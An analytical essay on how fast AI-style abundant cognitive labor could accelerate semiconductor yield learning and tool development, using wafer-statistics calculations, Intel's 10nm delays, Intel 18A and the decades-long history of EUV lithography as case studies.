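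Chipmakers raise yield by finding and removing the causes of defects one after another, a process known as yield learning. Futurum Group estimates that reaching a commercial yield once took three to six months after tape-out and now takes about a year at advanced nodes. Rapidus wants to return to three to six months.

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yield improves through deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs, not simply because a factory makes more wafers. This is encouraging for automation, because much of that work is analysis. But they also point out that some of the knowledge applies only where engineers developed the process, so a company loses part of it when it moves the process elsewhere. AI would still need wafers from the new factory to replace that knowledge.

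Rapidus has had to transfer its process, which derives from one that IBM announced in 2021, from IBM's site in Albany, New York, to Hokkaido. According to Tom's Hardware, Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to Albany, and about 80 of them later returned to Hokkaido to make the transfer and tune the process for production.

### How many wafers an answer takes

Early in yield learning, a single fix can raise the yield by ten percentage points or more, and engineers can see the effect on one wafer. Later improvements are smaller and much harder to detect.

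Suppose that the current process has a yield of 60% and a proposed change would raise it to 62%. The engineers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of chips they need for each version of the process:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.02² ≈ 9,300

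The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. At 600 chips per wafer, 9,300 chips fill about 16 wafers, so comparing the two versions takes 32 wafers, which is more than a full lot. The requirement changes quickly with the size of the improvement:

| Change in yield | Chips per version | Wafers per version |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | 350 | 1 |
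| 60% to 65% | 1,470 | 3 |
| 60% to 62% | 9,300 | 16 |
| 60% to 61% | 37,500 | 63 |

Detecting an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many wafers. If the chips are so large that only 60 fit on a wafer, the same two-point comparison takes about 155 wafers per version.

Engineers can't ignore small improvements in yield. Raising the yield of a 1 cm² chip from 60% to 62% means removing about 6% of the defects. A factory would need about 35 reductions of that size to cut its defect density tenfold, from 1 to 0.1 per square centimeter.

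Futurum Group puts the price of an advanced wafer at $20,000 to $30,000, so the 32 wafers would cost between $640,000 and $960,000. On a production line the net cost is much lower, because the company can sell the chips that work. This is a good reason to do much of the yield learning after production has started.

The calculation so far assumes that each chip succeeds or fails independently. In a real factory, a whole wafer can turn out slightly better or worse because a chamber was dirty or a film was too thick. If these differences give wafer yield a standard deviation of five percentage points, the two-point comparison takes 114 wafers per version instead of 16. If engineers could reduce the standard deviation to two percentage points, they would need 32 wafers per version.

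Lots also differ from each other. If engineers processed one lot the old way and another the new way, the difference between the lots could easily be larger than the effect of the change, and testing more wafers from the same two lots would not help. Engineers therefore split a single lot and treat both halves the same at every step except the one they are changing.

Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, measured how much this kind of variation matters. He repeatedly sampled detailed yield data from five factories to simulate the same controlled experiment in each. In four of the five, the chance of overlooking a 3% improvement in yield was above 20%. The noisiest factory had four to ten times as much noise as the least noisy, depending on how he measured it. He concluded that simply using more wafers was either expensive or ineffective.

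The number of wafers an experiment needs rises with the square of the noise, measured as a standard deviation, so a factory with four times the noise needs 16 times as many wafers for the same answer. Some chipmakers may learn many times more from a wafer than others whose thinking is just as good. Bohn's data are more than 30 years old, and factories now control their machines much more tightly, but they also have to control far more steps.

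Noise is a particular problem when researchers test many ideas. If AI proposes 100 changes that do nothing, about five will appear to affect the yield in tests with a 5% risk of a false positive. To keep the risk of even one false positive near 5% across all 100 tests, engineers need a much stricter threshold, and detecting a two-point improvement then takes about 37 wafers per version instead of 16. They could instead retest only the changes that looked promising, which uses fewer wafers but adds a cycle. Algorithms that choose experiments can reduce the number of tests, but not the noise in each result.

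### What better measurement can save

Engineers can often learn far more from a chip by measuring the cause they are trying to change than by running a final test that shows only whether the chip works.

For a 1 cm² chip, the earlier improvement in yield from 60% to 62% means that the defect density falls from 0.511 to 0.478 per square centimeter. Suppose the change works by removing two thirds of one type of defect, such as broken wires in a certain layer, whose density falls from 0.050 to 0.017. If engineers count only those defects, they need about 490 cm² of silicon per version to detect the difference. This is less than one wafer, compared with 16 wafers when they count all failed chips, because the other defects, which made up 90% of the total, no longer obscure the effect.

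Analyzing inspection images is probably the best opportunity for AI to reduce the number of wafers needed to answer a question. Software can sort millions of images by type of defect and compare them with the electrical results, which engineers have limited time to do. But somebody has to collect the images first. Some defects lie under other layers, where optical instruments can't detect them, and engineers have to cut the chip open to find them, which destroys it.

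Measuring wafers during processing can also save time. If a problem shows up at the twentieth layer, engineers may find it after 20 to 30 days, rather than months later in the final test, and can stop the lot or start a new one.

A count of one type of defect can mislead, however. A new cleaning step might remove particles but also weaken the film underneath, so the particle count improves while the yield falls. Only a full run with an electrical test at the end would show this, and better measurement does not shorten a full run. Engineers can use the better measurement to choose which changes to test in a full run, and then combine several of them in one lot.

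Measuring a rare failure rate takes many parts, however precise the instruments are. If nobody knows how a part fails, engineers have to test about three million parts without a failure before they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. Chips also have to keep working for years, so engineers speed up aging with heat and high voltage. To translate the results into years of normal use, they have to know how aging depends on temperature and voltage, and for a new material they have to measure that relationship too.

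## Intel's 10-nanometer delays and other failed yield ramps

Intel planned to introduce its 10-nanometer process in 2015 but did not mass-produce chips with it until 2019. The company had plenty of money, machines and experienced engineers, so the delay helps show what else holds process development back. Faster analysis of the same experiments would probably have saved about one year of the four-year delay. Better decisions at the start might have saved more, because Intel set an unusually ambitious target and introduced several new techniques at once.

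### From a 2015 target to volume production in 2019

Mark Bohr, a senior Intel engineer, gave the first public date in September 2012. According to Merritt (2012), in *Intel sees quad-patterned path to 10 nm chips*, Bohr expected the process in 2015 or later. Some layers would need four rounds of patterning, but Bohr considered this "still economical". The headline of CRN's *Intel Charts Course To 10nm Chips By 2015* left out the "or later". Intel's forecasts then moved as follows:

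| When Intel gave the forecast | Expected 10-nanometer production |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | 2015 or later |
| Before July 2015 | 2016 |
| July 2015 | second half of 2017 |
| Before April 2018 | second half of 2018 |
| April 2018 | 2019 |

Sources differ on the 2016 date. Electronic Design's *Intel Resets Clock on 10-Nanometer Manufacturing Process* (2018) gives the first half of the year, while Burt's *Intel Confirms Delay in 10nm Processors to 2017* (2015) puts the first processor, Cannonlake, late in the year.

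Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, announced the 2015 delay on a call with investors and said that the new date was for millions of units, not just samples (Intel, *Q2 FY2015 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2015). Intel filled the gap with a third generation of 14-nanometer processors.

Intel missed both its planned date and its planned volume. According to Intel's *Earnings Call Transcript 2018* (2018), the company was shipping 10-nanometer chips in low volume by April 2018, but yields were improving more slowly than it had expected. *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*, from Tom's Hardware, noted that Intel would not name the customers or the products. The chip that reached shops that year was a two-core laptop processor with its graphics disabled.

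Laptops with Ice Lake, Intel's first volume-produced 10-nanometer processors, went on sale in the second half of 2019. The server processors, whose larger chips are harder to make at a good yield, followed in April 2021. *In Intels Arduous Journey to 10 nm, Moore's Law Comes Up Short* (Latimer, 2018) had predicted in August 2018 that the server processors would not arrive before the third quarter of 2020.

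### Four risky choices

Intel wanted its 10-nanometer process to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into each square millimeter as its 14-nanometer process. Its target for the 14-nanometer process had been a 2.4-fold increase, and Krzanich said the usual increase at other manufacturers was 1.5- to 2.0-fold. Achieving a 2.7-fold increase purely by shrinking requires reducing every length to 61% of its old value, compared with 71% for a twofold increase. Narrower lines and gaps leave less room for error. A particle too small to matter on the old process can break a wire on the new one, and a slight misalignment can connect two parts that should be separate.

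To print such small features without EUV light, Intel used self-aligned quadruple patterning. The light it did use can print lines about 80 nanometers apart in a single exposure. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* describes how Intel made the fins of its transistors, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, with only 34 nanometers from one to the next:

1. Lithography prints temporary lines 136 nanometers apart.
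2. A machine coats the sides of each line with a thin film. Another removes the line itself, which leaves two narrow walls where there had been one line, 68 nanometers apart.
3. Etching transfers this pattern into a second temporary layer.
4. Coating and removing the lines again doubles their number, and the final pattern is 34 nanometers apart.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning adds only four steps to double patterning (three etches and one deposition) and no extra lithography. The greater danger is uneven spacing, because the final spacing depends on the width of the original lines and the thickness of both films. If the original lines are slightly too wide, wide and narrow gaps alternate across the wafer. The method also makes long parallel lines, which further masks have to cut in the right places. Krzanich said that some features needed four, five or six layers of patterning.

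Intel also used quadruple patterning for its finest wires, which were 36 nanometers apart. It presented this to investors as a world first (Mistry, 2017). Double patterning can reach about 40 nanometers, the spacing TSMC chose for the finest wires of its 7-nanometer process. Intel therefore had to double the pattern a second time to place its wires only 10% closer together.

The third risk was Intel's switch from tungsten to cobalt in the contacts, the small pieces of metal that connect each transistor to the wiring. According to WikiChip Fuse, Intel said this cut the resistance along the contacts by 60%. But a new metal requires new recipes for deposition, polishing and cleaning. If the cobalt does not completely fill a narrow trench, it leaves a hole that can break the connection immediately or after months of use. Polishing chemicals can also corrode the metal.

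Intel also moved the contact for the transistor's gate, which switches the current on and off. This contact normally sits to the side of the part that carries the current. Intel put it directly above that part, which made each cell (a small standard block of circuitry) about 10% smaller but placed the gate contact very close to the contacts for the transistor's two ends. If they touch, the transistor fails. According to WikiChip Fuse, Intel covered the gate with silicon nitride and the neighboring contacts with silicon carbide. An etch that removes only one of these materials can open the right contact even if the mask is slightly out of place.

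This protection added three steps. Like the memory cells at Rapidus, it has to work almost perfectly across a whole chip, and engineers cannot confirm that with a few wafers.

### What Intel admitted and what analysts inferred

In April 2018, Krzanich told investors that the delays came from a density target that was too high ("we bit off a little too much in this case") and from defects caused by the many rounds of patterning needed without EUV. He said that the transistors worked and performed as planned, and rejected an analyst's suggestion that something was wrong with the design libraries, which are sets of ready-made circuit blocks.

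Outside observers, not Krzanich, linked the delays to cobalt and to the contacts over active gates. Latimer listed quadruple patterning and new materials for contacts and wires among the likely causes, but wrote that one could only speculate because Intel had not disclosed all of its new techniques. Intel has never published a breakdown of defects by cause, so nobody outside the company can say how much each technique contributed.

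Even Krzanich's admissions need to be read with some care, since he was trying to reassure shareholders. He described the 2.7 target as perhaps 20% more aggressive than other manufacturers' targets, but 2.7 is 35% above the top of the range he had just given and 80% above the bottom.

### How much of the delay was waiting

The best evidence that Intel was waiting for wafers is Krzanich's statement that the company understood the yield problems and had defined the improvements, but needed time to implement and qualify them. The first Ice Lake laptops came about a year and a half later. If each learning cycle took 110 days, including 80 days of processing, as in the earlier example, Intel had time for only four or five cycles in a row. If Intel really knew what to do, smarter engineers could have done little to shorten the wait.

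But Intel may have understood less than Krzanich suggested. If engineers know the cause of every major defect, they should be able to predict roughly how fast the yield will rise, and Intel had just missed its own prediction again.

Intel's experience with the previous process also suggests that slow experiments were not the main problem. AnandTech's *Intel at ISSCC 2015* reports that Intel blamed the delay of its 14-nanometer process largely on extra internal testing and more complicated masking. Intel then reorganized its testing and moved wafers along sooner, and said that its 10-nanometer pilot lines were running 50% faster than the 14-nanometer lines had. Despite the faster experiments, the 10-nanometer process was years late, compared with a delay that Burt puts at several months for the 14-nanometer process.

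A shortage of machines does not explain the delay either. Bob Swan, then Intel's finance chief, told investors in 2018 that the company had bought 10-nanometer equipment it was not yet using. Krzanich added that about 80% of the equipment could move between one process and the next.

Some of the delay was a business decision. Krzanich said that Intel was slowing the start of production while it fixed the yield, and that it could do so because its 14-nanometer chips still sold well. Changes to the process and the architecture had improved the performance of those chips by more than 70% since their launch. Latimer pointed out that a company without strong competition has little reason to sell chips from a new process until they are cheaper to make than the old ones. A company under more pressure might have accepted a lower yield and started earlier.

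If the whole four years had consisted of such cycles, one after another, a staff that followed the same plan but did everything except the processing instantly would have saved a little over a year. To save more, it would have had to run fewer cycles.

### Poor choices and untested combinations

Krzanich said that Intel had set its ambitious target partly to meet its cost goals. Each new process makes a wafer more expensive, so a chipmaker has to fit more transistors on it to reduce the cost per transistor.

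The extra density was worth little compared with the risk. Going from a 2.4-fold to a 2.7-fold density increase puts 12.5% more transistors on a wafer, but if that lowers the yield from 80% to 71%, it cancels the whole saving in cost per working chip. A delayed process also brings in no revenue until it is ready.

The savings that WikiChip Fuse lists allow a rough estimate of what Intel could have left out. If contacts over active gates made cells 10% smaller, the process would have increased density by a factor of about 2.4 without them (2.7 × 0.9), the same as Intel's previous target. Intel also replaced two dummy gates between neighboring cells with a single gap, which saved about 20% of the area. With neither change, the factor would have been about 1.9, within the range of other manufacturers. This assumes that the savings multiply and that nothing else in the design would have changed.

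If Intel made a mistake about extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, it was to choose dimensions that were so hard to print without it. The decision not to wait for EUV looks much better. Display Daily's *Intel Seeks Sub-10nm* quotes Bohr as saying that EUV machines' throughput and reliability were not good enough. eeNews Europe's *EUV not needed at 10 or 7nm, says Intel* reports that chipmakers generally did not expect EUV to be ready in time for 10 nanometers.

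Intel also made the problem harder by combining several changes in one process. If each of four new techniques has an 80% chance of being ready on time, and the chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that all four will be ready, compared with 64% for two techniques. Four techniques also form six pairs that might interfere with each other, rather than the single pair formed by two. When a chip fails, engineers have to find which change caused it, and fixing one change may disrupt another that shares the same layers.

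Slow experiments help explain why a chipmaker would gamble on introducing several new techniques at once. If each new process takes two or three years to develop, introducing four techniques one at a time could take a decade. Combining them is much faster if they all work. A company that could run experiments faster would have less reason to combine them, so the effects of poor judgment and slow experiments are hard to separate.

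### The 7-nanometer delay

In April 2018, after Intel had recognized its mistakes with the 10-nanometer process, Krzanich said that its next process, at 7 nanometers, would use EUV and return to a 2.4-fold increase in density. He said Intel did not expect the same problems.

In July 2020, Intel announced that its 7-nanometer process was 12 months behind schedule. *Intel has fallen behind again on its next big chip manufacturing improvement* (Pressman, 2020) reports that Bob Swan, then chief executive, blamed a defect that kept the yield too low. Swan said that Intel had found the root cause and saw no fundamental obstacles, and that products would arrive in late 2022 or early 2023. Intel also prepared to use other companies' factories. It later renamed the process Intel 4, and the first processors went on sale in December 2023, almost three and a half years after Swan said Intel had found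 the cause.

Intel had corrected both errors it had admitted, but the process was still late. This could mean that each new process brings defects that nobody can predict without making wafers. It could also mean that Intel had unrecognized weaknesses in its management or engineering, or that moving to EUV later than TSMC left it with less experience. Intel has not published enough about the defect to settle the question.

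### TSMC's smaller steps and Samsung's large one

TSMC divided similar progress into more steps. It began volume production of its 7-nanometer process in 2018 without EUV, after a short-lived 10-nanometer process. In 2019 it introduced a version that used EUV for a few layers, and in 2020 a 5-nanometer process that used it for many more. Its engineers could therefore learn to use EUV machines in production on a process that already worked. Analysts quoted in Electronic Design in May 2018 expected other companies' 7-nanometer chips to compete closely with Intel's 10-nanometer ones, so the smaller steps had brought TSMC about as far.

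Latimer contrasted this "continuous refinement" with Intel's "big bang approach". But TSMC also benefited from making chips for many customers, including large numbers of phone chips, whose small size helps the yield. Caution did not guarantee success, either. GlobalFoundries, another contract manufacturer, abandoned its 7-nanometer process in August 2018 because of the cost.

Samsung took a larger step at 3 nanometers. In June 2022 it became the first company to start production with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side and controls the current better. TSMC kept its older transistor type at 3 nanometers and switched to gate-all-around at 2 nanometers. Samsung struggled to win large customers for its 3-nanometer process. Press reports blamed low yields, but their figures vary too widely to use, and Samsung has not published data to confirm them.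 The case fits the pattern of a large step going badly, but it is weak evidence on its own.

### Intel 18A

Intel's 18A process is the strongest evidence that a chipmaker can combine large changes successfully. It uses both gate-all-around transistors and backside power, in which the wires that supply electricity run underneath the transistors instead of competing for space with the signal wires above. In its January *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), Intel said that it was the only manufacturer selling chips with both. Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive, said that yields were in line with internal plans but "still below where I want them to be".

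Production then grew quickly. Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026) describes the first 18A laptop processors as in full-volume production by April. In July, Intel reported that second-quarter 18A output was about 25% above target and that the cost of its main 18A laptop chip had fallen by roughly half since the start of the year.

The reported yields are less reliable:

- In mid-July, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) relayed a market rumor of 85%, which it traced to a report by the investment bank KeyBanc.
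- In November, Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, gave 70%.
- Eight days later, EconoTimes' *Intel Shares Rise 5.38% After 18A-P Customer, Microsoft EMIB Plans* (2026) attributed the 70% to 18A-P, an improved version of the process.

A yield is also hard to interpret without the chip's size. A 70% yield would mean 0.36 defects per square centimeter for a 1 cm² chip but 0.09 for a 4 cm² chip.

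In July, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) covered a report that Intel had solved the problem of yields varying from one 18A wafer to the next. PCWPlus' *Az Intel végre kijavította chipgyártásának egyik nagy hibáját* attributes the report to BlueFin Research Partners, a market research firm. If the report is right, the fix may have mattered for experiments as well as for production, because Intel's engineers now need fewer wafers to tell whether a change has helped.

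Intel had reduced the risk of combining the two new features by testing them separately. In 2023 it presented a test chip that had backside power but the older, proven type of transistor, so its engineers could find problems with backside power without having to rule out the new transistors as the cause. This used extra wafers but probably made each result easier to interpret.

In October, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that Intel's manufacturing business was still losing money despite lower 18A costs. In November, Tan announced the first outside customer for 18A. Intel's technology chief clarified that the customer had chosen 18A-P, according to Rojas (2026) in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*.

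Intel says its next process, 14A, is improving faster than 18A did at the same stage. Its finance chief said Intel had not seen such performance since its 22-nanometer process, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. Intel has simplified the sequence of steps for 14A, and its engineers already have experience with gate-all-around transistors and backside power. These are the company's own statements about a process that will not reach high volume until 2028, and Intel was also confident about its 10-nanometer process when that was similarly far from high volume.

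### Would better researchers have avoided the delay?

A more capable staff might have reduced the delays, because the main risks were visible in the plan. Even without a test wafer, engineers could see that a 2.7-fold increase in transistor density was an unusually high target, that wires 36 nanometers apart would need an additional doubling of the pattern, and that introducing four new techniques together was riskier than introducing two. TSMC's engineers chose easier dimensions with the same kind of light. Better researchers might also have tested the new contacts on the 14-nanometer process first, as Intel later did with backside power on an established type of transistor.

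Better forecasts would have helped even if the process had been just as late. Latimer noted that a late process puts every product designed for it at risk. If Intel had known in 2015 that 10 nanometers would take until 2019, it could have planned more of its new designs for the 14-nanometer process from the start.

Intel's 10-nanometer plan looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Intel had taken large risks before and succeeded. It introduced transistors with fins at 22 nanometers, a generation ahead of the contract manufacturers, and in 2026 its finance chief still treated that process as a benchmark for falling defect density. A researcher who warned against new techniques in general would have been wrong about the 22-nanometer process. To be right about both processes, the researcher would have had to predict how often each 10-nanometer technique would fail among billions of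 features, and such rare failures are very hard to calculate without data from wafers.

Intel's staff was also already highly capable. Bohr had decades of experience and still judged quadruple patterning to be economical. Researchers with better judgment might have estimated, say, a 40% chance of serious trouble where Bohr estimated 20%, but executives would still have had to act on the warning, and Krzanich had cost targets to meet. AI researchers would not remove that pressure unless they also made the decisions.

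The 7-nanometer delay suggests a limit on what better planning can achieve. If a more cautious 10-nanometer process had still been one or two years late because of an unexpected defect, better judgment would have saved two or three years of the four-year delay. Instant thinking applied to the original plan would have saved about one year. This is a rough guess, since nobody can rerun the project with a different target.

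If the guess is right, thinking can replace more experiments than you would expect from the length of a learning cycle, because a good choice at the start removes whole cycles. But much of this gain comes from avoiding mistakes, so there is less to gain at TSMC, which made fewer of them and manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips.

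## Why new chip-making tools take decades

Researchers projected the first images with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in the mid-1980s, but the first products that relied on it reached shops only in 2019. Intel planned its 10-nanometer process without EUV because the machines were not ready. Skepticism, wrong bets and a lack of money caused part of the delay. The rest came from building machines, running them until something failed, and building them again. Unlimited thinking might have cut those roughly 33 years to about 15.

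### How an EUV machine works

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, while EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. No lamp produces enough of it, so ASML's machines make it from tin. Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, describe the method, which their teams at ASML and its subsidiary Cymer developed:

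1. A nozzle shoots out 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, each about 30 micrometers wide.
2. A weak laser pulse hits each droplet and spreads it into a larger, thinner target.
3. A much stronger pulse turns the target into a hot plasma, which gives off EUV light.
4. A curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light and sends it into the rest of the machine.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mask is also a mirror, with an absorbing pattern on top. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 67% of the light, so less than 2% is left after ten reflections. The source has to supply about 200 watts of EUV light to deliver roughly half a watt to the wafer, and producing that much light takes a laser of more than 20 kilowatts.

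The power of the light source determines how fast the machine prints wafers. At 250 watts, it can print about 125 wafers an hour. At 10 watts, it would print only 5 to 10, depending on how long it spends moving each wafer, which is enough for research but too slow for profitable production.

### From the first images to volume production

Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented his first EUV images in 1986 to an audience that did not believe him. In *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, VerWey (2024) recounts that reviewers for the US government rejected a similar proposal from Bell Labs that year, partly because they thought chips would never need such small features.

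American national laboratories took up the idea of printing chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and Intel invested $200 million in 1992. When the US government stopped funding the national program a few years later, Intel kept the researchers together and in 1997 formed a consortium, EUV LLC, to pay for their work. ASML started its own program that year and joined the consortium in 1999. ASML shipped two prototypes in 2006, a pre-production machine in 2010 and the first production model in 2013. According to *Making EUV*, an ASML history (Hofman, 2022), the head of the program once predicted volume production by 2006 and later admitted to being 13 years late.

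The light source took up most of the last decade. Fomenkov and colleagues give the power and efficiency of successive versions up to 2016, and Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, gives them for the 250-watt version:

| When | EUV power | Laser energy converted to EUV | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 10 watts | 0.8% | The droplet itself triggers the laser pulse |
| 2011–2012 | 30 watts | about 1% | A separate seed laser controls the pulse |
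| 2013 | 50 watts | about 2.5% | A weak first pulse spreads out the droplet |
| From 2014 | 40, then 80, then 100 watts | not given | A fourth amplifier, and mirrors to focus the laser |
| Early 2016 | 210 watts | more than 5% | A stronger seed laser and stronger amplifiers |
| 2017 | 250 watts | 6% | Better targets and steadier control |

Between 2011 and 2017, the power of EUV light sources doubled about every 16 months, counting only light steady enough for printing. Brief or unstable demonstrations can look much better. According to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited*, developers were already promoting an unstable 30-watt source in 2007.

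### Problems that appeared only in working machines

Process engineers can try a new setting on a machine that already works, but tool developers are testing the machine itself. They have to design it, order the parts, assemble it and run it before they learn anything from it. They can test some parts separately, much as process engineers do with a short loop. Cymer, for example, tried its stronger seed laser on an older set of amplifiers before building a complete new system.

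Experts did not know in advance which part would be hardest. ASML expected it to be the optics, but the German company Zeiss solved that problem fairly quickly. The light source looked promising at first, but the engineer who later led its development told Hofman, "And boy, we were wrong." In the first design, stray reflections drained energy from the laser, and its pulses were too irregular to heat the tin efficiently. At higher power, the lenses that focused the laser overheated. The plasma from one tin droplet also distorted the next, so engineers had to make the droplets fly faster and farther apart.

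Theory helped ASML's developers, who had computer models of how well different lasers would work before they chose a carbon dioxide laser in 2006. They later simulated the plasma in three dimensions, but they still had to check the simulations' accuracy against measurements.

The tin also dirties the collector mirror. Engineers fill the chamber with low-pressure hydrogen, which slows the flying tin and reacts with deposits to form a gas that pumps can remove. Some of that gas breaks down before the pumps remove it and puts tin back on the mirror. According to Fomenkov, the collector in an early production model lost 0.6% of its reflectivity per billion pulses. At 50,000 pulses per second, that is about 2.6% per day of continuous operation. The 250-watt model lost a quarter as much.

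Endurance tests take a long time however good the engineers are. Running a mirror for 100 billion pulses takes 23 days. The industry's early target for the most important parts was a lifetime of 30,000 hours, or more than three years. Engineers can extrapolate from shorter tests, but only if they know that nothing new goes wrong later.

Masks had a similar problem. A single particle on a mask can print the same defect on every wafer, and ASML's target was fewer than one new particle per 10,000 wafers. To be 95% confident that a machine meets this target, engineers need about 30,000 exposures without a particle, which takes ten days at 125 wafers an hour. Fomenkov's data show that ASML lowered the rate between 2016 and 2019 by using cleaner parts, adding a curtain of hydrogen and reducing static electricity. A thin protective film over the mask can also stop particles, but the version available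 in 2018 let through only 83% of the light, which has to cross it twice.

### Trial and error, money, suppliers or coordination

Limited funding slowed the early work. ASML gave its first prototype a small team and modest resources in 2001, just as a slump in chip sales was cutting research budgets. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to put a combined $6 billion into ASML in exchange for shares and further EUV research. ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography* reports that the light source produced about 25 watts in 2012 and 250 watts in 2017. The money may have helped, but better laser designs arrived in the same years, so it is hard to say how much it contributed. Even with the investment, the first products took another seven years.

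Suppliers also contributed to the delays. ASML makes only about 15% of an EUV machine itself, according to VerWey, and it bought Cymer, its light source supplier, for $2.5 billion because the source was so far behind schedule. Much of that delay came from how hard the physical problem was. ASML's ownership and money probably helped Cymer try more designs, but Cymer's engineers still had to build them.

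The need for the whole industry to move together explains less of the final delay than the weak light source does. Chipmakers had to develop new masks, resists and design software, and Hofman reports that they needed one or two process nodes to learn to use the machines. Resists improved about twofold between 2013 and 2019 on a combined measure of resolution, roughness and the light they need, but much of this happened while the industry was waiting for a more powerful source. Bits&Chips, a Dutch technology magazine, calls the weak source "by far the main reason" that EUV missed its planned introduction around 2010.

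Chipmakers also kept finding ways to print smaller features with DUV light, which made EUV less urgent in the early 2000s. EUV became clearly worth its price only when DUV required a great many steps. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometer chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV.

Physical trial and error therefore seems to best explain the delay after 2010, while money, skepticism and weak demand explain more of the delay before then. The two kinds of delay reinforced each other, since every missed power target gave investors another reason to doubt the technology.

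### What more thinking could have saved

Abundant cognitive labor would have helped most at the beginning. In 1997, an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among possible successors to DUV. Nikon kept working on electron beams until 2005, and Canon spent years on X-rays. Better analysis might have ruled out some of these alternatives earlier. More cognitive labor could also have sped up optical design, control software and the interpretation of failed tests, but mirrors would still have taken just as long to age.

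The table lists five redesigns of the source in six years, or about 14 months each. If thinking took up a third of those six years, doing it instantly would have saved two years. Better simulations might have let engineers skip one of the weaker laser designs, which would have saved most of another year.

A rough estimate for the whole project could look like this:

| Period | Actual time | With unlimited thinking |
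|---|---|---|
| First images to the start of industrial programs, 1986–1997 | 11 years | 3 years |
| Industrial programs to a pre-production machine, 1997–2010 | 13 years | 6 years |
| Pre-production machine to products, 2010–2019 | 9 years | 6 years |

The estimates for the first two periods are guesses, and they assume investors would have believed the better analysis. Development would take 15 years in total, which is 2.2 times faster. If we treat this speedup as a ceiling and use the 42.5% non-labor share of research costs at machinery companies, ρ is about −1.1, slightly below the range of −1 to −0.4 suggested earlier for process and tool development. A toolmaker that also spent its savings on more prototypes could speed up development further, because it could test several lasers at once.

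### The second generation came faster

ASML's High NA machines can print lines about 8 nanometers wide instead of 13. Workers had just finished installing the first one at an Intel factory when Cutress saw it in April 2024 (*Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, 2026). In July 2026, ASML announced that Intel was using High NA in volume production for some layers of its newest laptop processors. Going from installation to volume production took 27 months, compared with almost nine years for the first generation of EUV.

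High NA needed new optics, but the light source and much of the surrounding technology already existed. Engineers could also learn from far more wafers. Fomenkov's figures show that EUV machines processed about 2 million wafers between 2011 and 2017. High NA machines had passed 1 million by September 2026, including those used in tests and research, according to Evertiq's *Intel Foundry and ASML report High NA EUV production milestone* (2026).

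The comparison makes High NA look somewhat easier than it was. ASML had already spent nearly a decade developing the machines, and volume production began about a year later than ASML had planned in 2022. Intel can also print the same layers with ordinary EUV machines, so it risked little by starting early.

The full benefits will again require other companies to change. High NA prints half as large an area at a time, so a large chip needs two exposures that join precisely. 황 (2026) reports in *인텔·ASML, 하이 NA EUV 양산 확대⋯웨이퍼 100만장 적용* that Intel supports this method with today's 6-inch masks and is discussing standards for 6-by-12-inch masks with mask makers, software companies and materials suppliers.

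Developing more powerful EUV light sources still takes years. In February, van Gerven (2026) reported in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* that ASML had demonstrated a 1,000-watt source. heise online's *EUV Lithography* says it should be ready for mass production by 2030. Fomenkov's 2019 slides put the usual gap between a demonstration and a product at about two years, so ASML's greater wealth and experience have not made this step faster.

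### China and other late entrants

A company that starts late already knows things ASML had to discover, such as to use tin instead of xenon, which ASML tried first. If not knowing such things had been ASML's main obstacle, a latecomer should be able to copy its work quickly.

China's effort to build an EUV machine gives mixed evidence. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relies on unnamed sources, describes a prototype that former ASML engineers completed in Shenzhen in early 2025, using some components from old ASML machines. They completed it about six years into a government push for self-sufficiency in chips, while ASML took nine years from the start of its program to its first prototypes. The Chinese prototype produces EUV light, but as of August 2026 it had still made no chips, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps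 examined* (2026).

China's government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. A 2030 date would be five years after the prototype was built, whereas one of ASML's 2006 prototypes printed test chips in 2008. The Chinese team has trouble obtaining precise optics because of export controls and ASML's exclusive arrangement with Zeiss. It may therefore know what to build but be unable to make the parts.

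China has also been slow to develop older machines. In 2002, it set up a company to build DUV machines, and in 2004 ASML shipped its first immersion DUV machine, which uses a layer of water to sharpen the image. Yet DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company has only now delivered its first five immersion machines, which chip factories are still testing. The delay was partly due to technical difficulty, but Chinese chipmakers also had little reason to test domestic machines because they could buy better ones from ASML, and toolmakers need those tests to improve.

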